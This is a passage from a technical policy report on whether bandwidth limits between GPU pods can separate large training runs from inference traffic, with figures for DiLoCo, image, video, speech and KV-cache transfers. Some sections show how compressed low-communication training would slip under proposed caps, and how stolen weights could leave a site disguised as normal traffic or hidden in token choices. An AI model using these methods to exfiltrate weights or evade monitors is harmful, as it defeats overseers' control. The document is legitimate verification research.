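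Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs. Its participants, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, connected over the ordinary internet and trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. It beat LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU but scored lower on several other tests, including HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning (80.6 against 84.3 per cent). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models had different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate any loss of performance caused by the training method. The results still show that a model of this size can learn well with very little communication.

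The published settings are enough to estimate the run's traffic. One compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 GB. Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens between exchanges, which would take about 11 minutes if each of eight GPUs sustained 10^15 operations per second. Under that assumption, a participant uploaded about 3 MB/s on average, or 0.4 MB/s per GPU. Downloads were much larger, because every participant fetched the updates of all the others selected for that round. With 20 contributors, each GPU would have received nearly 8 MB/s. A monitor that recorded only outgoing traffic would have missed about 95 per cent of the exchange.

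It is unclear how far these results extend to frontier training. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eightieth of the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and about half the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training. It is also unclear whether the results hold with many more copies of the model. Google's main tests used eight copies, while Meta's cluster, divided into pods of 128 GPUs, would have 128. With sixteen copies, a model of 2 billion weights lost four percentage points on image benchmarks, although Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and longer training to reduce the loss.

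DiLoCo also needs each copy of the model to fit within its pod. Lucid Computing allows 8 to 16 bytes of memory per weight for training, compared with one byte for inference. At that rate, a 72-GPU rack with 13.5 TB of GPU memory could train a model of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion weights. A larger model would have to span several racks, and its activations would cross between them at every inner step, however rarely the copies synchronise. For the 60-trillion-weight model in Lucid Computing's calculations, spread over 36 racks, this traffic comes to about 380 MB/s per GPU before the activations are compressed.

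### A range for comparison

Scher and Thiergart allowed for low-communication training by assuming that the copies would exchange 100 times less data, 100 times less often. For the Llama example:

- 812 GB ÷ 100 = 8.12 GB per exchange
- 6.2 s × 100 = 620 s between exchanges
- 8.12 GB ÷ 620 s = 13.1 MB/s per pod, or about 0.1 MB/s per GPU

Their illustrative cap of 1 Mb/s per pod is about a hundredth of this, so it would slow even this efficient kind of training about a hundredfold, which is the slowdown they aimed for.

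The combined reduction of 10,000 was a rough guess. The evidence for exchanging updates less often came from models of about a billion weights or fewer, and the evidence for compression came from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Nobody has since demonstrated a 10,000-fold reduction in a large pretraining run. Compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step, Google's 24-step interval and 4-bit compression reduce traffic by a factor of 96, and Covenant-72B's settings reduce uploads by a factor of about 2,200. The 10,000-fold case is still a sensible allowance for progress.

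The next table applies each method to the Llama example, with 128 GPUs per copy. The low-communication rows assume that the published settings would still work for a model of that size.

| Training method | Sent per GPU |
|---|---|
| Fully sharded, with Meta's settings | 3 GB/s |
| Conventional, 16-bit gradients | 1 GB/s |
| Every 24 steps, 4-bit updates (Decoupled DiLoCo) | 11 MB/s |
| Every 30 steps, 73-fold compression (Covenant-72B) | 0.5 MB/s |
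| Scher and Thiergart's adjusted case | 0.1 MB/s |

A reasonable range for pretraining across pods of this size is therefore 1 to 3 GB/s per GPU for conventional methods and 0.5 to 11 MB/s for low-communication methods that have worked in practice, with 0.1 MB/s as a cautious lower bound. Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate because most of its work is generating text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin successfully used a limit of 500 KB/s per GPU, which would slow conventional training by a factor of at least 2,000. This limit is about equal to the upload rate in the Covenant-72B row, so it would slow that kind of training mainly by restricting the much larger downloads.

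## Request traffic for text, images and video

An interconnect limit has to leave enough bandwidth for users. If a pod holds a whole model copy and handles each request by itself, the only traffic that regularly crosses its boundary is prompts and files coming in and answers going out:

traffic in = requests per second × bytes per request

traffic out = answers per second × bytes per answer

A simple way to estimate text traffic is to multiply tokens per second by bytes per token. Four published estimates still differ by a factor of 600 per GPU, partly because the same token can take up as few as 2 bytes or as many as 200.

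### Four estimates for text

Scher and Thiergart began with Meta's measurements of Llama 3.1 405B, in which 16 GPUs read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. They scaled this up to a pod of 128 GPUs and allowed 17 bits per token, enough to give each of the 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary its own number:

- 5,000 tokens/s ÷ 16 GPUs × 128 GPUs = 40,000 tokens/s
- 40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85 KB/s per pod

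The same 16 GPUs generated answers more slowly, at about 1,000 tokens per second, or 17 KB/s leaving the pod. Scher and Thiergart used the larger figure for reading prompts as the requirement, as if the service did almost nothing else. They thought compression could shrink text to less than one bit per token, but left this out to keep the estimate pessimistic.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated about 1.4 MB/s for 72 GPUs, 30 times as much per GPU as Scher and Thiergart. They assumed two bytes per token, almost the same as Scher and Thiergart, but had each GPU handling 10,000 tokens per second. That rate comes from benchmarks of DeepSeek-R1 by the research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek-R1 needs much less computation per token than Llama 3.1 405B because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small fraction of its 671 billion weights for each token, whereas Llama uses all of its weights.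 The benchmarks also covered newer chips.

Lucid Computing worked from the speed of the hardware. A rack of 72 GPUs running at half its peak speed performs 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second, and reading a token takes two operations for each active weight. For a model with 400 billion active weights:

- 3.6 × 10^17 ÷ (2 × 4 × 10^11) = 450,000 tokens/s
- 450,000 tokens/s × 4 bytes = 1.8 MB/s per rack

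The four bytes are letters, because users send text rather than token numbers. Lucid Computing then tripled the result to cover encryption, web protocols and repeated transmissions, which gives 5 to 6 MB/s of incoming traffic. It estimated outgoing text at 1 to 2 MB/s, based on about 100,000 generated tokens per second.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) gives the highest estimate, 40 GB/s for a site with 100,000 GPUs, which is intended as an upper bound. Almost all of this traffic is metadata. Chatbots usually stream their answers, so words appear on the screen as the model produces them. In OpenAI's format, every message in the stream repeats an identifier, a timestamp, the model's name and several other fields, about 200 bytes in all, and often contains just one token. At 2,000 tokens per second, each GPU would send 400 KB/s.

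| Estimate | Tokens per second per GPU | Bytes per token | Traffic per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 312 | 2.1 | 0.7 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 10,000 | 2 | 20 KB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 6,250 | 12 | 75 KB/s |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* | 2,000 | 200 | 400 KB/s |

An operator has a lot of control over the number of bytes per token. If a separate server outside the pod converts text to token numbers and adds the packaging to the answers, only the numbers cross the pod's boundary. If the pod does this work itself, its traffic can be a hundred times higher for the same service. Putting ten tokens in each message also reduces traffic, to about 24 bytes per token. Cankaya and colleagues recommend this to stop an inspector from guessing the text from its digital fingerprint, and they expect that users would hardly notice.

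Current hardware is faster than any of the four estimates assumed. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists recent results from MLPerf, an industry-standard set of benchmarks. In a preview submission, a Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs generated 1.18 million tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, or about 16,400 per GPU. Sending the token numbers alone would take 2.4 MB/s per rack. With 200 bytes of packaging for every token, the rack would send 237 MB/s, nearly twice Lucid Computing's proposed cap of 125 MB/s. In the version of the benchmark that demands the fastest responses, the rack generated 650,000 tokens per second, which with the same packaging would be 131 MB/s, still above the cap.

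Scher and Thiergart's illustrative cap of 1 Mb/s per pod is more outdated. A pod of 128 Vera Rubin GPUs would need 4.2 MB/s for its token numbers, 34 times the cap. But Scher and Thiergart warned that the available throughput data were poor and that a real limit would need input from developers.

Incoming text can also exceed Lucid Computing's estimate if the operator reuses KV caches. With Lucid Computing's random routing, a pod must reprocess the entire conversation for each request, so its computing speed limits how much text it can take in. In an ordinary cluster, the operator tries to send each conversation back to the machines that still hold its cache, so the chips process only the new part, though the user's software may resend the whole history. If nine tenths of the incoming text were already in the cache, the same rack could accept up to 4.5 million tokens per second, or 18 MB/s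 before any overhead. Such prompts are common with AI agents, which call the model again after every action with a history that has barely changed.

### The MIRI experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared training and inference on two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server had two A100 GPUs, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. A 100 Gb/s Ethernet link joined the servers, so each could send the other at most 12.5 GB/s. Inside each server, the GPUs exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of what NVLink would have allowed. A small program on each server recorded the bytes and packets the server sent and received.

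| Workload | Model | Task | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-weight Mixtral | fine-tuning on web text | 2–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | DiLoCo, one exchange every 500 steps | spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Text | Llama 2 70B | answers of up to 1,024 tokens | about 10 KB/s |
| Images | Stable Diffusion XL | pictures of 1024 × 1024 pixels | peaks near 700 KB/s |
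| Video | Wan2.2 | 5-second clips of 480 × 832 pixels | lower than images |

Both conventional training runs used full sharding across the two servers, so the contrast with inference looks somewhat larger than it would if the servers had exchanged only gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also give a lower figure of about 1 GB/s in their main comparison with text, but the gap is so wide that a twofold or threefold difference matters little.

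Text and image requests arrived at the same rate, one every two seconds. Answers of about 500 words, or 3 KB, would account for 1.5 KB/s of the 10 KB/s of text traffic. The rest was presumably prompts, message overhead and background traffic. The image traffic peaked at 700 KB/s, or about 1.4 MB per image. Each 1024 × 1024 image would take 3.1 MB uncompressed, at three bytes per pixel, so the server was probably sending files in a lossless format such as PNG.

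Video produced less traffic than images even though each clip contains 81 frames. The GPUs took so long to compute a clip that the network was idle most of the time.

A caption in the write-up describes image traffic as "roughly an order of magnitude below training levels", but the write-up's figures show a much larger gap. Training traffic of 2 to 3 GB/s is about 2,900 to 4,300 times the image traffic of 700 KB/s, and even a separate, lower training figure is 1,400 times as high. The caption is probably a mistake, but a reader who took it literally would conclude that a modest increase in image requests could close the gap.

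A better reason to be cautious about the image result is that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the request rate, so 700 KB/s measures the load they applied and not what the hardware could have produced. One of their alerts went off when a server transferred more than 2 GB in an hour. A legitimate image service sending one 1.4 MB picture every two seconds would transfer 2.5 GB and trigger it. Their protocol also suggests a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s between servers, and 700 KB/s, or 5.6 Mb/s, falls within that range. They recommend adjusting limits to the request rate and output size, which their image results strongly support.

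### The DiLoCo run

To imitate an operator trying to evade the limit, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B first with servers that communicated at every step, then with DiLoCo, in which each server trained its own copy for 500 steps before the two servers exchanged outer gradients. DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. It also replaced a steady flow of 2 GB/s with occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, separated by long gaps. The spikes still set off an alert with a threshold of 1 MB/s.

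The average would also have been too high. The baseline needed about 5,000 seconds to transfer 10 TB at 2 GB/s. Over the same period, 100 GB averages 20 MB/s, 20 times the threshold.

The size of the spikes suggests that the copies exchanged their 8 billion outer gradients as 32-bit numbers. Each server would then have sent 32 GB and received 32 GB, a combined average of 0.21 GB/s over the five-minute windows in the graphs, which is close to the observed spikes. At that size, a total of 100 GB would allow only one or two exchanges in the whole run, enough to show DiLoCo's traffic pattern but too few to show how well a model trains with it.

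This evader also did not compress its updates. At 1 MB/s, sending 32 GB takes almost nine hours. The compression that Lidin and colleagues used for Covenant-72B would shrink the same update by a factor of 146, to about 220 MB, which would take less than four minutes to send. Each server would probably need longer than that for 500 training steps, so the cap would hardly slow the run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they tried only a basic version of DiLoCo and do not know whether a dangerous training run could get by with much less traffic. Their result shows only that a limit of 1 MB/s catches uncompressed DiLoCo on a small model.

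### What four GPUs could not test

The inference results have a similar weakness, because the text model, Llama 2 70B, ran on a single server and so sent no activations between servers. The model needs 140 GB at two bytes per weight, which fit in the server's 160 GB of GPU memory. Its activations take 16 KB per token, so if it had been split across both servers, generating one token per second would have produced more traffic than the measured 10 KB/s.

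The tests therefore could not produce any of the flows that might break the assumption. Prefill and decode ran on the same machine, so no KV cache crossed the network, and no model was large enough to need its experts spread over several servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that they left out KV caching, but vLLM, which ran the text model, keeps a KV cache on the GPU by default. They probably mean that they did not share caches between requests or move them between machines.

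### Images on current hardware

Image traffic depends mainly on how fast the GPUs work and whether they compress the pictures. In MLPerf results from 2025, NVIDIA listed 4.07 pictures per second per GPU for Stable Diffusion XL. The file sizes below are 3.1 MB uncompressed, 1.4 MB for the lossless files implied by the MIRI experiment, and an assumed 300 KB for a good-quality JPEG:

- uncompressed: 4.07 × 3.1 MB = 13 MB/s per GPU
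- lossless: 4.07 × 1.4 MB = 5.7 MB/s per GPU
- JPEG: 4.07 × 0.3 MB = 1.2 MB/s per GPU

All three exceed the 500 KB/s per GPU that worked in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. Lucid Computing's cap allows about 1.7 MB/s per GPU, which is enough only for the JPEGs.

Stable Diffusion XL is a fairly old and small model, and newer ones take longer per picture. In NVIDIA's tests on a single H100, Stable Diffusion XL made 0.98 pictures per second, while the larger Flux model made 0.20. For pictures of the same size, Flux would generate about a fifth of the traffic. An operator running a fast, low-quality image service would therefore need a much higher limit than one running a slow, high-quality service on the same chips.

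Scher and Thiergart suggested two ways around the problem. The operator could limit most pods to text and add extra oversight for the few that handle larger outputs. Alternatively, it could compress data before it crosses the boundary and decompress it on the other side. Compression seems easier, since users usually receive compressed files anyway. The pod must compress images before encrypting them, because encrypted data looks random and barely compresses.

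### Video on current hardware

Generating video takes so much computation that a rack produces very few clips. According to MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs MLPerf, Wan2.2 generates the whole clip at once, starting with noise and removing it in repeated passes. Each position in the model's representation of the clip covers 32 × 32 pixels over four frames, so a five-second clip at 720 × 1280 pixels has 19,320 positions. The model processes all of them together in each of the benchmark's 20 passes. When MLCommons designed the test, many systems needed several minutes per clip.

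The fastest system in NVIDIA's list, a rack with 72 GB300 GPUs, completes 0.655 clips per second. Each clip has 81 frames:

- 81 × 720 × 1280 pixels × 3 bytes = 224 MB per uncompressed clip
- 0.655 clips/s × 224 MB = 147 MB/s per rack, or 2 MB/s per GPU

Video compresses very well because consecutive frames are similar. At 5 Mb/s, an ordinary rate for streaming at this resolution, a five-second clip takes 3.1 MB:

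- 0.655 clips/s × 3.1 MB = 2 MB/s per rack, or 28 KB/s per GPU

A rack that compresses its video clips thus sends about as much data as one that sends text as token numbers. This agrees with the MIRI experiment, in which video caused less traffic than images, and should hold while video models are this slow. Without compression, the rack would exceed Lucid Computing's cap.

Video models are getting faster, though. In a separate test that times one clip at a time, a 72-GPU rack made a five-second clip in 5.7 seconds. That is almost as fast as someone can watch it, but the whole rack serves only one viewer, and its GPUs send traffic to each other inside the rack as they work together. If a future model let every GPU generate a live stream, each would send about 0.6 MB/s compressed, or 45 MB/s uncompressed. Even the compressed stream would exceed a limit of 500 KB/s per GPU.

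### Photographs, speech and other large inputs

Users also send images to models. Reading an image takes far less computation than generating one, so a GPU can read many more images per second than it can generate. Lucid Computing treats image input as the worst case for incoming traffic. It estimates that an image takes up 50 to 150 bytes for each token the model reads from it, compared with about 4 bytes for text. A rack fully busy with image-heavy requests would receive 30 to 60 MB/s, about half the proposed cap.

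A smaller model can receive much more data. MLPerf now includes a test based on the online shopping company Shopify, in which the 235-billion-weight model Qwen3-VL sorts products into categories. MLCommons says each request contains the seller's title and description, a list of possible categories, and a JPEG photograph encoded as text, which makes it a third larger. A Vera Rubin rack handles 2,393 of these requests per second. If the average photograph were 100 KB, or 133 KB after encoding, the rack would receive 318 MB/s, or 4.4 MB/s per GPU. At this request rate, traffic would stay below Lucid Computing's cap only if the average request were smaller than 52 KB.

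Lucid Computing's estimate is lower because it assumes a model with 400 billion active weights, while Qwen3-VL activates only 22 billion per token and so needs much less computation to process each photograph. In training, gradient traffic per GPU does not depend on a model's size, but request traffic rises as models get smaller because the same chips can serve more requests. A traffic limit based on the largest model in a data centre may therefore be too tight for smaller ones.

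There is demand for such work, but it may not fill many racks. MLCommons reports that Shopify processes 40 million products a day. One Vera Rubin rack could categorise that many in under five hours, although Shopify also runs several other tasks on each product.

Speech recognition is a more extreme example. NVIDIA's 2025 results give 5,667 tokens per second per GPU for Whisper, a small model that turns speech into text. People speak at about 150 words per minute, or 3.3 tokens per second, so one GPU can transcribe some 1,700 seconds of speech every second. Uncompressed sound of the quality that Whisper uses takes 32 KB per second:

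- 1,700 × 32 KB/s = about 54 MB/s per GPU, uncompressed
- 1,700 × 3 KB/s = about 5 MB/s per GPU, compressed as for a phone call

A service transcribing a large archive of recordings could plausibly run at this rate for days. Its request traffic per GPU would be the heaviest of any workload discussed here, although the outgoing text would be only 23 KB/s, at about four bytes per token.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. The list often takes up more space than the passage, so embedding requests often produce more outgoing traffic than incoming. Lucid Computing allows for about 10 MB/s of outgoing embeddings per rack, or 140 KB/s per GPU, again for a model with 400 billion active weights. Companies usually use much smaller models for embeddings. A model with 4 billion weights that used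 the chips as efficiently would produce a hundred times as much, about 14 MB/s per GPU, but small models rarely use large chips that efficiently.

With live video, an operator may receive a lot of data that the model never processes. Suppose users stream video at 5 Mb/s from their phones and the model processes one frame per second, using about 1,000 tokens per frame. At Lucid Computing's rate of 450,000 tokens per second, a rack could handle 450 streams. If the full streams entered the pod, they would take 281 MB/s, more than double the cap. A server outside the pod could extract the needed frames first and remove most of this traffic.

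### Comparison with training

The table shows how much request traffic one recent GPU could handle if fully occupied. The compact column applies if the operator compresses data or sends text as token numbers. Real services have quiet periods, so they would average less.

| Workload | Rate per GPU | Compact | Bulky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text (DeepSeek-R1) | 16,400 tokens/s | 33 KB/s | 3.3 MB/s, one message per token |
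| Generating images (Stable Diffusion XL) | 4.1 images/s | 1.2 MB/s | 13 MB/s, uncompressed |
| Generating video (Wan2.2) | 1 clip every 110 s | 28 KB/s | 2 MB/s, uncompressed |
| Reading photographs (Qwen3-VL) | 33 requests/s | 3.3 MB/s, without text encoding | 4.4 MB/s, with text encoding |
| Transcribing speech (Whisper) | 1,700 s of sound per second | 5 MB/s | 54 MB/s, uncompressed |

Conventional training sends 1 to 3 GB/s per GPU in the Llama example, at least 200 times as much as any of the compact flows and about 20 times as much as uncompressed speech. The assumption therefore holds for request traffic compared with conventional training. However, the hundred-thousand-fold difference that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured is specific to text and to a lightly used server.

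The low-communication training methods that have worked in practice would send 0.5 to 11 MB/s per GPU. Legitimate services that handle images or speech fall in the same range, so no single limit on average bandwidth could stop this training and still allow all these services. A regulator would have to set different limits for different services, or require operators to keep media processing in separate pods, as Scher and Thiergart suggested.

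Faster chips do not change the comparison much, because they speed up both training and inference, but they do make fixed limits outdated. The Vera Rubin rack processes 83 per cent more photographs per second than the GB300 rack, which is one generation older. A cap that left a comfortable margin on the older rack could slow down an honest operator who upgraded to the newer one.

### Outbound limits at a frontier lab

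Frontier labs do not publish how much traffic their inference produces. The closest first-hand evidence is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. These include "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are much larger than ordinary answers, a thief trying to copy them would have to send an unusual amount of data, which security systems could detect and block.

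This suggests that a frontier lab can serve customers on a large scale with some limit on outgoing traffic. Anthropic gives no figures for its limit and calls the measure experimental. In May 2025, it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make theft very difficult before anyone detected it, which implies that they were not yet that low.

It is hard to prevent model theft by limiting a whole site's outbound traffic. If 100,000 GPUs each generate 2,000 tokens per second, the numbers identifying those tokens take up roughly 400 MB/s. A limit just above that rate would let a thief who displaced the normal traffic copy a 1 TB model in about 42 minutes. The packaging that a streaming service adds to the tokens would raise normal traffic to 40 GB/s, and a limit at that level would allow the copy in 25 seconds. A limit on each rack works much better. At 2.4 MB/s, enough for the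 token numbers from a Vera Rubin rack, copying the model from one rack would take nearly five days.

A thief could also hide the weights inside normal answers. When a model has several reasonable choices for the next word, the choice can carry a little information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even if an inspector rechecked the answers, 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 Mb/s this way, enough for a 1 TB model in less than three days. No bandwidth limit would reveal this, because the amount of traffic would stay the same.

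Anthropic also writes that the controls forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Evidently the company did not fully understand these flows beforehand. An inspector should therefore be wary of an operator's estimate of its own traffic, even an honest one, unless measurements support it.

The controls are even less informative about traffic inside a data centre, because they apply only to data leaving a secure environment. Gradients, expert traffic and KV caches that stay within that environment do not count towards the limit.

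## Adding KV cache transfers between servers

The estimates of request traffic assume that the same chips read the prompt and write the answer. Many large services now use different machines for the two jobs, and those machines have to pass the KV cache between them. The cache for one token is thousands of times larger than the token itself. This traffic can match the volume of gradient synchronisation, and can exceed it for some AI agents.

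### Why operators separate the phases

Prefill speed depends mostly on a chip's arithmetic, and decode speed mostly on its memory. When one GPU does both, processing a new prompt slows the answers the GPU is already generating. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Prefills Are Equal*, measured this slowdown with Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. Processing one new prompt of 1,024 tokens slowed 200 answers in progress by about 48 per cent.

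Prefill-decode separation removes this interference. It also lets an operator choose the number of machines for each phase, and even use different chips for each.

In exchange, every request needs a large transfer. Some systems send the cache layer by layer while prefill is still working on later layers, which hides the delay if the network is fast enough. Others fetch it after prefill finishes, while the user waits.

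### The size of the cache

For the usual kind of attention, the size follows from the model's design:

cache per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 covers the key and the value. KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads with 128 numbers each, stored at two bytes per number:

- 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

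Yoon and Yu (2026), in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, calculate that the KV cache for a context of 64,000 tokens takes up about 21 GB. The cache for each token is therefore about 160,000 times the size of a two-byte token number.

Newer models store less. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, uses multi-head latent attention, which replaces the separate keys and values with one compressed list per layer. Ayoub, Fama and colleagues report in *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d* that the model stores 576 one-byte numbers in each of 78 layers, or about 45 KB per token. Hybrid models store even less, because most of their layers keep a fixed-size summary and only the remaining layers have a cache that grows with the prompt.

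| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a prompt of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 328 KB | 10.7 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 KB | 1.5 GB |
| Moonshot AI's internal hybrid model | 22 KB on average | 0.7 GB |

The same prompt sent as token numbers would take 66 KB.

### Moonshot AI's measurements

The size of the cache does not give its traffic, which also depends on how quickly the chips read prompts:

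traffic = cache size ÷ prefill time

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a study by the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured this rate for several open models on servers with eight H200 GPUs. The table gives the results in Gb/s per server, and the last column converts the 32K result to bytes per GPU.

| Model | Attention | 1K tokens | 8K | 32K | 128K | Per GPU at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
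| MiniMax-M2.5 | conventional | 4.9 | 32.9 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 940 MB/s |
| Qwen3-235B | conventional | 4.1 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 21.5 | 520 MB/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | hybrid | 4.1 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 130 MB/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | hybrid | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 73 MB/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | hybrid | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 40 MB/s |

For the two conventional models, traffic peaks at medium prompt lengths. Short prompts use the chips inefficiently, so the server produces cache slowly. The rate falls for very long prompts because attention computation grows roughly with the square of the prompt length, while the cache grows only linearly. Ring-2.5-1T has its highest rate at 1K tokens, probably because its fixed-size summaries are large compared with such a short prompt.

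The study calculates that a prefill cluster of 512 H200s processing 32K-token prompts would need 3.8 Tb/s of outgoing bandwidth for MiniMax-M2.5, 2.1 Tb/s for Qwen3-235B and about 170 Gb/s for Ring-2.5-1T. It concludes that conventional models need prefill and decode to share the fast network of a single data centre, while hybrid models could have the two phases in different data centres.

Moonshot examined that possibility in a case study of its internal hybrid model with a trillion weights. A cluster of 32 H200s handles prefill for long prompts and sends the caches over a 100 Gb/s connection to a second cluster of 64 H20s, a slower NVIDIA chip. The second cluster does all the decoding and handles prefill for shorter prompts. About half of the requests exceed 19,400 uncached tokens, the threshold for a long prompt, and those average about 44,000. The H200 cluster sends about 13 Gb/s, or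 51 MB/s per H200.

Moonshot measured the model's speed in each phase and used a throughput model to calculate how the whole service would perform, so the 13 Gb/s is an estimate for a steady workload. It leaves out the caches of the shorter prompts, which travel between servers inside the H20 cluster.

If the two clusters were in different data centres, this arrangement would also increase the traffic an inspector sees at the edge of each site. Cankaya estimated that ordinary requests and answers produce less than 0.4 MB/s per GPU, and each H200 would send more than a hundred times as much.

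### Comparison with gradient synchronisation

The figure for MiniMax-M2.5 converts to:

- 3.8 Tb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 475 GB/s
- 475 GB/s ÷ 512 GPUs = 0.93 GB/s per GPU

Gradient synchronisation for Llama 3.1 405B came to about 1 GB/s per GPU with 16-bit gradients. A byte counter at the edge of a prefill pod would therefore show almost the same traffic for a legitimate inference service as for a large training run, without the hundred-thousand-fold gap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured.

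Ring-2.5-1T sends 23 times less than MiniMax-M2.5, but its 40 MB/s per GPU is well above the 0.5 to 11 MB/s of the low-communication training methods that have worked in practice. A cap high enough for Ring's cache transfers would barely slow those methods. But under Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s per rack, the cache of one 32K-token prompt would take 86 seconds to leave the rack with Llama 3.1 70B, and 6 seconds with Moonshot's hybrid model. An operator could not offer a usable service with prefill and decode on opposite sides of such a boundary, although it could keep both inside one pod.

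One weakness of the comparison is that it counts only the prefill machines, while gradients leave every machine in a training run. Including the decode machines lowers the average outgoing traffic per machine. But the decode machines receive everything the prefill machines send, so if a service had three prefill GPUs for each decode GPU, each decode GPU would receive about 2.8 GB/s.

The measurements also assume that the prefill machines have a constant supply of long, entirely uncached prompts. Real services have quiet hours and prompts of mixed lengths. With 1K-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.5 sends only 77 MB/s per GPU.

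Most importantly, the comparison sets one model's inference against a different model's training. The chips are not the problem, since an H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100s that Meta used, with more memory. But MiniMax-M2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so a GPU reads prompts much faster with it than with Llama 3.1 405B. Llama has 126 layers and the same KV heads as the 70B version, which gives 516 KB of cache per token. At the 312 prompt tokens per second per GPU in Scher and Thiergart's estimate:

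- 312 tokens/s × 516 KB = 0.16 GB/s per GPU

That is about a sixth of the traffic from synchronising Llama's gradients. The gap is wider for Qwen3-235B. Only 22 billion of its 235 billion weights are active for each token, so training it with the same batch size per model copy as Llama would send about 11 GB/s per GPU, about 20 times its cache traffic in Moonshot's test.

So training still sends more traffic when both workloads use the same model and the prompts are new. This is little help to an inspector who can only count bytes, because the inspector does not know which model is running and may have to apply one limit to many models.

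### Agents and repeated transfers

These figures are for prompts that the service has not seen before. An AI agent, such as a coding assistant, sends nearly the same history again after every action, often dozens of times per task. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of their own work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They found long contexts and short outputs. Yoon and Yu kept the calls from this trace that fit within Llama 3.1 70B's context limit. The median call they kept had a context of 66,700 tokens, of which only about 1,100 were new.

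If the prefill machine still has the cache from earlier calls, it computes only the new tokens. The decode machine needs the whole context, however. If the scheduler picks a decode machine that does not already hold the earlier part, the full cache crosses the network again:

- 66,700 tokens × 328 KB = about 22 GB for the whole context
- 1,100 tokens × 328 KB = about 0.4 GB for the new tokens

Caching therefore greatly increases the traffic per GPU, because it removes most of the computation but none of the transfer. Yoon and Yu used prefill times measured on H100s to calculate that the median call of this kind needs 28.6 GB/s per GPU during prefill, which lasts less than a fifth of a second. A GPU that processed only such calls, without pause, would have to send at about that rate all the time, which is nearly 30 times the gradient traffic in the Llama example. At the 60 per cent load used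 in many of their simulations, it would average about 17 GB/s.

The amount of cache sent between servers depends on the scheduler. According to Yoon and Yu, the schedulers in Moonshot's and DeepSeek's published designs choose the decode machine by load, and the full cache is sent every time. An operator can instead try to keep each session on one decode machine. In Yoon and Yu's model, the cache would still be gone for 7.6 per cent of calls, but the average transfer would fall from 22 GB to about 2 GB per call. A fully busy prefill GPU would then send about 2.6 GB/s, which is within the range for conventional training.

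Ayoub and colleagues, who work at Red Hat and IBM, provide a test on real hardware. They ran GLM-5.2 on 64 H200s, 48 for prefill and 16 for decode, with requests based on recorded Claude Code sessions. The system took in 431,000 tokens per second, including those already in a cache. They do not report the traffic between the two groups, but it can be estimated:

- 431,000 tokens/s × 45 KB = 19 GB/s if every cache entry crossed the network
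- about 11 GB/s if the decode machines already held 45 per cent of the entries, as they did in a smaller test at the same number of simultaneous requests
- 11 GB/s ÷ 48 prefill GPUs = about 0.2 GB/s sent per GPU
- 11 GB/s ÷ 16 decode GPUs = about 0.7 GB/s received per GPU

This figure is far below Yoon and Yu's, partly because GLM-5.2's cache is a seventh of the size and nearly half of it was already in place. It also reflects the speed of a whole system, including queues and delays, rather than the needs of a single call. It is probably the better guide to an efficient modern service, though it comes from a benchmark, not a service with customers.

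Li and colleagues suggest avoiding most of these transfers by letting the decode machine process the later prompts in a conversation itself, so that the cache would cross the network only after the first prompt. In the same test on an H100, a short addition to a long cached context slowed other users' answers in progress by about 2 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a new prompt. But no fixed rule was best for waiting time, writing speed and total output at once, so their system decides separately for each request, and some transfers remain.

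### What production records show

Production data on this traffic are scarce, and none of the published records give its volume in bytes. Yoon and Yu analysed a week of records that Alibaba published from one application that ran prefill and decode on separate servers. In the median hour, transferring the cache took 1.10 times as long as prefill. The network was therefore an important part of the delay, but we cannot calculate the volume of traffic without the cache sizes or link speeds.

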